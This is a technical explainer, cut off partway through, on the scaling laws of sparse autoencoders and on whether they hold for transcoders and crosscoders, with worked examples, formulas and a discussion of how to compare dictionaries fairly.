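# Scaling laws for sparse autoencoders, and whether they hold for transcoders and crosscoders

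## What are sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders, and what is a scaling law for them?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are tools for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that a person can inspect. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs. Each tool is a much simpler network, called a dictionary, that researchers train on activity recorded inside the network they are studying, called the subject model. A dictionary contains thousands or millions of learned units, called latents, and only a small fraction are active at any moment. A scaling law for a dictionary is a formula for how its error falls as researchers make it wider or train it for longer. Researchers have measured such laws in detail for sparse autoencoders but only rarely for transcoders and crosscoders, so it is still unclear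 whether one law fits all three.

The basic idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

### The vectors inside a transformer

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to that vector. In a notation adapted from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*:

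$$x^{\ell} = r^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attention}^{\ell}, \qquad y^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad r^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + y^{\ell}$$

Here $r^{\ell}$ is the token's vector entering layer $\ell$. The attention block adds information from other tokens, giving $x^{\ell}$. The MLP, a feed-forward block that works on each token separately, computes an output $y^{\ell}$ from $x^{\ell}$, and the layer adds $y^{\ell}$ to $x^{\ell}$. The running vector that each block adds to is called the residual stream. Its value at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Below, an activation means any of these vectors for one token.

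Single numbers in these vectors, and single neurons in an MLP, usually can't be interpreted on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the favoured explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in space. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are almost at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, because one active concept then looks like a faint trace of several others.

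Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that when concepts are rare, a network will accept some interference between them in order to store more of them. They trained a tiny network to compress five concepts of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was usually absent, it stored extra concepts at an angle to each other, because rare concepts seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. Elhage and colleagues added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons don't prove that real networks use superposition either. The forum post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* treats them only as suggestive evidence, and Bricken and colleagues describe how a neuron can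 be polysemantic without any superposition. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. The model's loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

Suppose superposition is roughly right. Then the task is to recover a long list of concepts from a short vector. Bricken and colleagues write the activation as a bias plus a weighted sum of directions:

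$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

where $n$, the width of the dictionary, exceeds the dimension of $x$. In general this has no unique solution, because there are more unknown strengths $z_i$ than there are numbers in $x$. It becomes solvable only if nearly all of the $z_i$ are zero. Even then the exact problem is computationally intractable at scale, and an SAE is a cheap approximation which guesses all the strengths in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues thought the cheapness partly a virtue: a stronger algorithm might dig out features that the subject model itself has no means of using. For an MLP of 512 neurons they trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents wide, on 8 billion activations.

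### Four dictionaries in one notation

Let $\sigma$ stand for the sparsity rule, the step that sets most latents to zero, and let $D$ be the number of layers in the subject model. A sparse autoencoder at layer $\ell$ is then

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{error} = \lVert x^{\ell} - \hat{x}^{\ell}\rVert^2$$

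Each latent has one row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines how strongly it activates, and one column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction $d_i$ that it contributes to the output. The SAE must reconstruct the activation it receives as input. Researchers also train SAEs on other activations, such as $y^{\ell}$, using the same equations. Only sparsity makes reconstruction hard, since a wide dictionary could copy its input if every latent were available.

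A transcoder has the same encoder. What changes is the target:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{error} = \lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\rVert^2$$

A transcoder receives an MLP's input and must produce the MLP's output, so it has to imitate the MLP's computation instead of copying its input. Dunefsky and colleagues describe it as a wide MLP with few active units that replaces the original narrow, dense one.

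Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which handles many layers at once:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{D} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{error} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{D}\lVert x^{\ell} - \hat{x}^{\ell}\rVert^2$$

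A crosscoder takes in the residual stream at every layer and reconstructs it at every layer. Each latent has a single activation strength for the whole model but a separate decoder vector for each layer, so one latent can represent a concept whose direction changes from layer to layer. With a separate SAE for each layer, a concept that persists through ten layers would take up ten latents, one in each SAE. Lindsey and colleagues call this basic version of the crosscoder acausal, because a latent's strength can depend on layers later than some of those it reconstructs. They also tried a weakly causal version, in which each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones.

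The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the causal arrangement to MLP outputs. In the form that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used, each layer has its own set of latents $z^{\ell}$, and the prediction for one MLP draws on the latents of its own layer and of every earlier one:

$$z^{\ell} = \sigma(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{\ell'}, \qquad \text{error} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{D}\lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\rVert^2$$

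| Dictionary | What goes in | What must come out | Vectors for each latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | $x^{\ell}$ | $x^{\ell}$ | 1 encoder, 1 decoder |
| Transcoder | $x^{\ell}$ | $y^{\ell}$ | 1 encoder, 1 decoder |
| Crosscoder (acausal) | $x^{1},\dots,x^{D}$ | $x^{1},\dots,x^{D}$ | $D$ encoder, $D$ decoder |
| Cross-layer transcoder | $x^{\ell}$, for latents of layer $\ell$ | $y^{\ell},\dots,y^{D}$ | 1 encoder, $D-\ell+1$ decoder |

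The last column matters because it determines training compute. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an acausal crosscoder with $n$ latents takes as much training compute as $D$ separate SAEs with $n$ latents each. A CLT has $D(D+1)/2$ decoder matrices. On a 36-layer model that is 666, compared with 36 for separate per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The equations for these methods look similar, but the methods may not scale the same way.

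### One reconstruction by hand

Suppose an SAE has five latents and its input activations each contain three numbers. Its biases are zero, and each latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector. The activation is $x = (2.2,\ 2.1,\ 2.0)$, and the sparsity rule keeps the two largest latents.

| Latent | Direction | Match with $x$ | After the sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
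| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.56 | 0 |

The match, or pre-activation, is the dot product of the direction with $x$. The decoder multiplies the direction of each of the two remaining latents by its pre-activation and adds the results: $3.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.0 \times (0, 0, 1) = (1.8,\ 2.4,\ 2.0)$. That misses $x$ by $(0.4,\ -0.3,\ 0)$, a squared error of 0.25. If three latents were allowed, latent 3 would supply the missing piece and the error would drop to zero, so accuracy would improve at the expense of sparsity.

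A transcoder with the same encoder would compute the same strengths, 3.0 and 2.0, but its decoder vectors would be in the space of MLP outputs. If they were $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$ and $(0, 1, 0.25)$, the prediction would be $(1.5,\ 2.0,\ -1.0)$. If the true MLP output were $(1.4,\ 2.2,\ -1.0)$, the squared error would be 0.05.

### How to keep most latents silent

The oldest method passes the matches through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and adds a penalty to the training loss. In the example, a ReLU alone would leave four latents on. The penalty is $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, the sum of the activation strengths times a coefficient $\lambda$. This L1 penalty is easy to train with, but it grows with the strength of the active latents as well as their number. For one active latent with a unit-length direction and a correct strength of $p$, the loss $(p-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest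 at $z = p - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.4$ a latent that should have a strength of 3.0 ends up at 2.8. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that scaling the encoder down and the decoder up also shrinks the penalty, without changing the output. Researchers prevent this by holding decoder vectors at unit length or by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. In a crosscoder, Lindsey and colleagues multiply by the sum of the lengths over all layers.

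JumpReLU addresses the shrinkage by giving each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Matches below the threshold become zero, and matches above it pass through unchanged. With thresholds of 1.0, the worked example would keep 3.0 and 2.0 intact. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with a penalty on the number of active latents, $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$. That count jumps when a latent crosses its threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful slope for training. They instead estimate a slope from how often matches fall close to the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues also use JumpReLU in their CLTs, but with a penalty based on the tanh function. This penalty levels off for strong latents, so it behaves more like a count than L1 does.

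TopK removes the need for a sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest latents on each token, set the rest to zero and train on reconstruction error alone. The drawback is that an uninformative token gets as many latents as an informative one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number vary by keeping the $B \times k$ largest latents across a batch of $B$ tokens. Their dictionary for GPT-2 Small used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Because a single token at inference has no batch to select from, they then replace the selection with a fixed threshold, the average over batches of the smallest activation kept.

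These rules differ in what happens to L0, the number of latents active on a token, when the dictionary gets wider. TopK sets L0 directly, so $k = 32$ means 32 active latents at any width. A penalty instead sets $\lambda$, the amount each active latent adds to the loss. The gradient that Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive for a JumpReLU threshold is zero when a borderline activation reduces reconstruction error by exactly $\lambda$. A wider dictionary contains different and usually more specialised latents, so the number that reduce the error enough to offset the penalty changes, and L0 changes even if $\lambda$ stays the same.

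The link between $\lambda$ and L0 is also hard to correct for. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which uses a related architecture with an L1 penalty, doubling $\lambda$ from 0.0008 to 0.0016 cut L0 from 51.0 to 12.4 in one set of dictionaries with 131,072 latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for JumpReLU on synthetic data, where L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of $\lambda$. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses an automatic tuner that keeps adjusting the coefficient until L0 reaches its target. Even a penalty designed around a target can miss it. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues aimed for 360 active latents in a JumpReLU CLT but got 452, because their penalty faded as L0 approached the target.

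Dictionaries that researchers group as equally sparse can still differ in L0. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists JumpReLU SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B at widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536. In the group labelled as about 160 active latents, the measured L0 values are 155, 150 and 125. Differences of this size can distort a fitted scaling law. Suppose, using hypothetical exponents, that error falls as $n^{-0.15}$ with width and as $k^{-0.2}$ with the number of active latents. Someone who compared the narrowest and widest of these dictionaries and assumed constant L0 would estimate a width exponent of about 0.134 instead of 0.15, because the widest has fewer active latents. Bussmann and colleagues left JumpReLU out of their comparison across widths for this reason. Gao and colleagues kept the penalty-based rules in theirs, but had to interpolate between trained dictionaries to estimate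 the error at a common L0.

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents during training, but switching to a threshold at inference can change that average. When Zhuo and colleagues extended BatchTopK to a CLT with a budget of 360, the dictionary used only 289 latents at inference. The thresholds were too high because they had estimated each latent's threshold from the batches in which it fired, where it was unusually strong.

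### What the axes of a scaling plot measure

The vertical axis is usually the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which many papers call normalized MSE. For a target $t$, a dictionary's prediction $\hat{t}$ and the mean target $\bar{t}$,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert t - \hat{t}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert t - \bar{t}\rVert^2}$$

An FVU of 0 is perfect, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. If the activations in the worked example had an average squared distance of 5 from their mean and the average error were 0.25, the FVU would be 0.25 / 5 = 0.05. For a CLT, Zhuo and colleagues compute the FVU at each layer and take the unweighted average. The same FVU need not mean that an SAE on the residual stream and a transcoder on an MLP's output do equally well, because they have different targets and therefore different denominators.

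Reports of width and L0 should specify whether they count latents per layer or over the whole model. Zhuo and colleagues give width per layer, so their CLT with a width of 32,768 on a 36-layer model has about 1.18 million latents, and their budget of 360 active latents averages 10 per layer. Ameisen and colleagues give totals over all layers, from 300,000 to 10 million for their 18-layer model. An active crosscoder latent contributes to every layer, so it can reasonably be counted either once for the whole model or once for each layer it helps to reconstruct. The first count makes crosscoders look much sparser relative to a stack of SAEs than the second does.

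An SAE's nominal width can also overstate how many latents it uses. Some latents die, meaning they stop activating on any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die, and they cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict the error that the live ones leave. In their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, only 7% were dead. Dead latents can distort a scaling law if their share grows with width. The error then stops improving because the added latents do nothing, but on a plot this looks the same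 as a genuine limit on how low the error can go.

### Power laws, exponents and floors

The simplest scaling law is a power law, $L = A\,n^{-a}$, where $L$ is the error, $n$ the width, $A$ a constant and $a$ the exponent. Taking logarithms gives $\log L = \log A - a\log n$, which is a straight line with slope $-a$ on a log-log plot. Any two points on the line determine the exponent. For example, if a dictionary with 1,000 latents has an error of 0.300 and one with 10,000 has an error of 0.212, the base-10 logarithm of the error falls from −0.523 to −0.674 as that of the width rises from 3 to 4, so the exponent is 0.151.

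With exponents this small, the error falls slowly as the dictionary gets wider. If $a = 0.1$, doubling the width multiplies the error by $2^{-0.1} = 0.933$, a 6.7% reduction, and halving the error takes a dictionary 1,024 times as wide. If $a = 0.2$, doubling the width reduces the error by 12.9%, and halving the error takes a dictionary 32 times as wide. A difference of 0.1 between two exponents can therefore determine whether halving the error is practical.

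Often the line bends. The usual repair is to add a constant:

$$L = A\,n^{-a} + B$$

$B$ is the irreducible loss, or floor, that the error approaches as width grows. Gao and colleagues found that including such a term substantially improved their fits, and they suggest unstructured noise in the activations as one possible source.

A floor changes what the slope of the plot means. Differentiating the formula gives a local slope of $a(1 - B/L)$ in size, so the exponent that one reads off is the true one times the share of the error that is still reducible. Take $A = 1$, $a = 0.2$ and $B = 0.1$:

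| Width $n$ | Reducible part $n^{-0.2}$ | Total error $L$ | Exponent read off since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.2500 | 0.3500 | – |
| 32,768 | 0.1250 | 0.2250 | 0.127 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0625 | 0.1625 | 0.094 |
| 33,554,432 | 0.0313 | 0.1313 | 0.062 |

The reducible part halves on every row, as expected for an exponent of 0.2. The total falls more slowly, and a straight line through all four points has a slope of 0.094, less than half the asymptotic exponent. Exponents from fits with and without a floor are therefore different quantities and are not directly comparable. This is easy to miss over a short range of widths. Over a factor of four, the curve bends so slightly that a straight line seems to fit well whether or not there is a floor.

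The fitted floor $B$ is also specific to the widths, training method and sparsity level used in the fit, and is not a proven limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with only one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the whole space densely with latents, but that such a dictionary would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Low error therefore doesn't guarantee an interesting dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that better reconstruction and sparsity do not establish that a dictionary has recovered the features that generated the activations.

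## What would it mean for one objective to govern all three?

A single optimization problem covers every dictionary described so far. Take some inputs $u^1,\dots,u^P$ and some targets $t^1,\dots,t^Q$, all of them vectors that the subject model holds while processing the same token. The task is to choose encoders, decoders and a sparsity rule $\sigma$ that solve

$$\min\ \sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert t^{q}-\hat t^{q}\rVert^2, \qquad z=\sigma\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{P}W^{p}_{\text{enc}}u^{p}+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat t^{q}=W^{q}_{\text{dec}}z+b^{q}_{\text{dec}}$$

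while keeping L0 within some budget. The problem also needs a mask, which lists for each latent the inputs it may read and the targets it may write to. All its other weights stay at zero.

With one input and one target, both equal to $x^{\ell}$, the objective is that of an SAE. Changing the target to $y^{\ell}$ gives a transcoder. Using the residual stream at all $D$ layers as both inputs and targets, with no mask, gives an acausal crosscoder. For a CLT, the inputs are the $D$ MLP inputs, the targets are the $D$ MLP outputs, and the mask lets a latent of layer $\ell$ read only $u^{\ell}$ and write only to $t^{\ell},\dots,t^{D}$. A stricter mask, under which each latent reads and writes at a single layer, turns a crosscoder into a stack of SAEs and a CLT into a set of PLTs. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a hybrid of an SAE and a transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream before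 an MLP and reconstruct both that vector and the MLP's output.

The shared equations imply that the best possible crosscoder can't have a higher error than the best possible stack of SAEs with the same total number of latents and the same total L0, because the stack is a crosscoder with a mask, and a mask only removes options. This holds if the sparsity rule treats each latent separately, as JumpReLU does. The same goes for a CLT and a set of PLTs. If both errors followed power laws without floors, the less restricted dictionary could not have the smaller exponent, because its error would eventually exceed the other's. But the inequality is between ideal dictionaries, which training may not find. It also doesn't apply to SAEs and transcoders, since they have different targets and neither is a special case of the other.

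### Who claims that the methods are one

Lindsey and colleagues write that one can think of autoencoders and transcoders as "special cases of the general family of crosscoders", but only in passing, in a research note that they ask readers to treat like results from a lab meeting. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) refines this idea, saying that crosscoders generalize SAEs, while causal crosscoders, which predict later layers from earlier ones, generalize transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues make the strongest claim, that SAEs, transcoders and CLTs "differ only in their inputs and outputs".

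These claims are correct about architecture, as the general problem above shows, but they don't establish how fast the error falls. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) also treats the three methods as one family, but adds that methods for decomposing networks lack solid theoretical foundations and that it is unclear how the resources needed to scale them compare.

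### What the unified theory proves

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to supply some of that foundation. Their general problem has one input vector and one target vector, and they obtain crosscoders by joining the activations of several layers end to end. They leave out biases. They also assume that the subject model contains $m$ true features, and that the input and the target are both linear in them:

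$$u = W_{\text{in}}f, \qquad t = W_{\text{out}}f$$

Here $f$ is the vector of true feature strengths. The strengths are nonnegative, the features are independent, and each is active with probability at most $p$. Every column of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ has length one, so every feature has a direction in both the input and the target.

If features are rare enough, two of them seldom occur together, and the loss splits into one term for each feature:

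$$\tilde L=\sum_{d=1}^{m}M_d\,\lVert w^{d}_{\text{out}}-W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,w^{d}_{\text{in}})\rVert^2$$

The weight $M_d$ is the probability that feature $d$ is active alone, times its mean squared strength when active. Tang and colleagues show that this approximation differs from the true loss by at most $m^2p^2C$, where $C$ is the largest squared error on any input. They state the result for $p \le 1/m$, but at $p = 1/m$ the bound equals $C$, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed $C$ anyway. The approximation is reliable only when tokens have far fewer than one active feature on average, whereas SAEs on language models typically use dozens of latents per token. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may degrade substantially at the sparsity levels common in practice.

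Within this approximation, they prove that the problem is piecewise biconvex. When the set of latents each feature switches on is fixed, finding the best decoder for a fixed encoder is an ordinary least-squares problem with no false minima. Finding the best encoder for a fixed decoder is also a convex problem, but optimizing both together is not. The proof doesn't depend on the target, so it applies to SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders. It would also hold for a CLT, whose mask forces some weights to zero, because each half of the problem stays convex.

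Training can get stuck in such a landscape. One example from Tang and colleagues has two features at right angles, two latents and a limit of one active latent at a time. Latent 1 fires for both features and outputs their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, while latent 2 is dead. The error is 0.5 for each feature and 1 in total, although using one latent for each feature would give zero error. Changing the decoder alone can't reduce the error, nor can changing the encoder alone while each feature still activates the same latent. They prove that configurations like this exist for every achievable way of dividing the features among latents in which some latent gets two or more.

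With more latents than features, a dictionary can reach zero approximate loss without recovering any of the true directions. The loss is zero whenever the dictionary maps each $w^{d}_{\text{in}}$ to the matching $w^{d}_{\text{out}}$, and there are many ways to do that. The paper also proves that setting the encoder to $W_{\text{in}}^{\top}$ and the decoder to $W_{\text{out}}$ gives a loss of at most $m^2\mu^2\sum_d M_d$, where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between two input directions. This bound is informative only if $m\mu$ is below one. In the paper's benchmark, $m = 1{,}000$ and $\mu = 0.1$, so the bound is 10,000 times the loss of a dictionary that always outputs zero. The actual loss may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

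Two theoretical papers from 2026 address whether an SAE's dictionary is unique. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives conditions under which a sufficiently compact and sparse dictionary is unique, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether repeated training runs find the same dictionary. Both papers address which directions a dictionary learns, but uniqueness at every width would not determine how quickly error falls as width increases.

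The unified theory predicts no scaling exponent. Its main results on good and bad solutions assume at least as many latents as true features, but an error that keeps falling with width suggests that the dictionary still has too few latents. Tang and colleagues do not guarantee that gradient training reaches a global minimum, and they leave convergence rates to future work.

The assumptions also remove much of what separates a transcoder from an SAE. They give every feature of the target a direction in the input, so the MLP can only translate features from one set of directions to another. The theory doesn't cover an MLP that detects "bridge" and "San Francisco" together and writes a new feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Real MLPs seem to compute new features like this, since the hybrid dictionary of Lindsey and colleagues contained a distinct group of latents that wrote almost entirely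 to the MLP's output.

### Same objective, different results

Tang and colleagues tested the dictionaries on synthetic data built to have the linear structure their theory assumes. They placed 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 16,000 latents, then counted a feature as recovered if some encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. Even on this data, a TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features, a crosscoder 56.4% and a transcoder 23.6%. It's hard to say how much of the gap is due to the type of dictionary, because the transcoder and crosscoder results are given without a sparsity rule. Among the SAEs, changing only that rule moved recovery from 0% (ReLU and JumpReLU) to about 85% (TopK). Recovery is also a different quantity from reconstruction error.

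*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison, with the opposite ranking. Its transformer's MLPs contain a TopK step, so every MLP output is an exact sum of a few vectors from a known list of 8,192. An SAE and a transcoder, each with 8,192 latents, both had to produce this output, the SAE from the output itself and the transcoder from the MLP's input. The transcoder's task was arguably harder, because it was not given the target as input, but it scored better on every metric, with 4 or 16 active latents and with two different sparsity rules, over three random seeds each. A likely reason is that this MLP, unlike an ordinary one, has the same form as a transcoder, so there is an exact solution for the transcoder to find.

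### Why the data affect the rate

A simple model by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, shows where an exponent can come from. Suppose each feature is either present at strength one or absent, and one latent is enough to capture it. The best use of $n$ latents is then to cover the $n$ most frequent features. If the $i$-th most frequent feature occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the error that remains is

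$$L(n)\ \propto\ \sum_{i>n} i^{-(1+\alpha)}\ \approx\ \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

so the scaling exponent is $\alpha$, a property of the data. Squared error and sparsity are both in the objective, but neither determines $\alpha$.

The model extends easily to features of different strengths. Each feature is then weighted by its frequency times its squared strength, and strength depends on where it is measured. If all features are equally strong in an MLP's input and occur with frequency proportional to $i^{-1.2}$, an SAE on that input has an exponent of 0.2. If the MLP writes rarer features more weakly, so that their squared strength in its output falls as $i^{-0.1}$, the weights for a transcoder fall as $i^{-1.3}$ and its exponent is 0.3. Doubling the width would then cut the SAE's error by 13% and the transcoder's by 19%, although the features, the tokens and the objective are the same.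 Tang and colleagues exclude this case by giving every feature direction length one in both spaces.

Floors can differ for a similar reason. If part of the floor is unstructured noise in the target, we have no reason to expect the same amount of noise in an MLP's output as in the residual stream.

Experiments on SAEs alone show that the exponent can change even when the method doesn't. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted one form of law to 844 JumpReLU SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and the width exponent varied with the geometry of the activations. Switching layers is a smaller change than replacing an activation with an MLP's output or with the activations of every layer at once.

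### Three grades of transfer

"The same scaling law" can therefore mean several things, and the evidence needed for each is different. Write the error of a dictionary of type $T$ as

$$L_T(n,k)=A_T(k)\,n^{-a_T(k)}+B_T(k)$$

The claim that SAE laws carry over to the other types comes in three grades:

- Grade (a), the same form: this equation fits every type, but each has its own constants.
- Grade (b), the same numbers: the exponents $a_T$ and floors $B_T$ are also close to one another when width, sparsity and data match.
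- Grade (c), one surface: a single fitted function predicts the error of all three types, including dictionaries that the researchers left out of the fit.

A function of width and sparsity alone could reach grade (c) only if grade (b) held too. A function that also took in some measured property of the target, such as how feature strengths fall off, might not need grade (b), because an SAE and a transcoder could then have different exponents and still follow one law. Zaher and colleagues try something similar for SAEs across layers. The decisive test would be to fit the function on SAEs, measure the same property of an MLP's output, and predict a transcoder's error before training it.

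A shared objective only gives reason to expect grade (a), which is weak evidence of anything deeper. Michaud and colleagues borrowed their mathematics from Ari Brill's theory of why neural networks in general follow scaling laws, in which a network divides its capacity among many separate parts of the data. That theory produces the same power law without any dictionary or sparsity rule. In an SAE, the power law can also have two different causes. A larger SAE may find new features, or it may use the extra latents to reduce its error on features that vary along a curve or surface instead of being present or absent. If error on features of this second kind falls as $n^{-\beta}$, the overall exponent in the model of Michaud and colleagues is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Two dictionaries could therefore have identical exponents when one is finding new features and the other is mostly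 subdividing old ones.

Over a short range of widths, a power law can fit well even if the error has a floor or follows a different form altogether. For example, a hypothetical error might fall by 0.02 with every doubling of width, from 0.34 at 8,192 latents to 0.32 at 16,384 and 0.30 at 32,768. This is not a power law, since the error would reach zero at a finite width. But a power law drawn through the two end points misses the middle one by only 0.2%. Two widths can't test the form at all, because some power law passes through any two points. Zaher and colleagues had only two widths at most of the layers they studied.

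### What a fair comparison has to match

Grades (b) and (c) require dictionaries that differ as little as possible except in type. Some mismatches distort the exponent, while others shift only the constants.

| Condition | What can differ | What a mismatch distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Count per layer or over all layers | $A$, by a factor of $D^{a}$ |
| L0 | Count per layer or over all layers | Constants, and which dictionary looks sparser |
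| Tokens | Number, source, treatment of outliers | Exponent, if wide dictionaries need longer training |
| Compute | Cost per latent | Which dictionaries count as the same size |
| Target normalization | Divisor, and weight of each layer | $A$ and $B$, sometimes the exponent |
| Sparsity rule | TopK, JumpReLU, L1 | Exponent, if L0 drifts with width |

The choice of width convention doesn't affect grade (b) as long as the number of layers stays fixed, but it does affect grade (c). For a 36-layer model and an exponent of 0.15, switching from per-layer to total width changes the constant $A$ by a factor of 1.7.

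A crosscoder and an SAE can't always be matched on both width and compute, because a crosscoder latent takes more compute to train than an SAE latent. Lindsey and colleagues found that the crosscoder had lower loss than SAEs at equal total width but higher loss at equal compute, so the result of the comparison depended on whether width or compute was held fixed.

Equal numbers of tokens don't ensure equal training either. If $k$ is fixed, each latent in a dictionary four times as wide has, on average, a quarter as many active tokens to learn from. Zhuo and colleagues trained every CLT on 3.2 billion tokens because the reconstruction error had levelled off by then. They also discarded tokens whose activations were more than 20 times the average length, nearly all of which were the first in a sequence. Under squared error, a token at that threshold could count for as much as 400 ordinary ones.

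Normalizing all errors by one constant rescales $A$ and $B$ but doesn't change the exponent. Zaher and colleagues instead divide each token's error by that token's own squared length, which gives small activations more weight than FVU does and could change the exponent. Combining errors from many layers is also a problem, because a sum of power laws is generally not a power law. Suppose two layers start with equal errors and have exponents of 0.1 and 0.3. The slope for their average is 0.2 at first but falls to 0.14 after a 1,024-fold increase in width, because the layer with the smaller exponent then contributes most of the error. A crosscoder's overall exponent therefore depends on how the researchers weight the layers.

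Even if every dictionary is trained with an L1 penalty, the form of that penalty can favour one type. Lindsey and colleagues considered two forms for crosscoders. If a latent has a decoder vector of length one at each of 18 layers, its penalty per unit of activation is 18 when the lengths are added, but only $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ when the vectors are treated as one long vector. They used the sum, which makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. The other form gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active latents, so a crosscoder trained with it would look better on a plot of those two quantities.

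Researchers can't match the target in the usual comparison of an SAE with a transcoder, because the target is what distinguishes the two. If their scaling exponents differ, either the method or the target could be responsible. *Sparse Transformer* removes that ambiguity by training the SAE on the MLP's output. The equivalent baseline for a crosscoder is a stack of SAEs on the same layers, and for a CLT, a set of PLTs.

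## How does an SAE's error depend on width and sparsity?

Most of the evidence on SAE scaling goes back to one set of experiments at OpenAI. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with many combinations of width and sparsity, and fitted a single formula to their error at the end of training. Later fits mostly reuse that formula or a simpler version of it.

### How the measurement worked

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and from a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself. They used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and a layer five-sixths of the way through each model in the GPT-4 series. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it had specialised in predicting the next token. Their early attempts on the last layer of GPT-2 small gave worse results.

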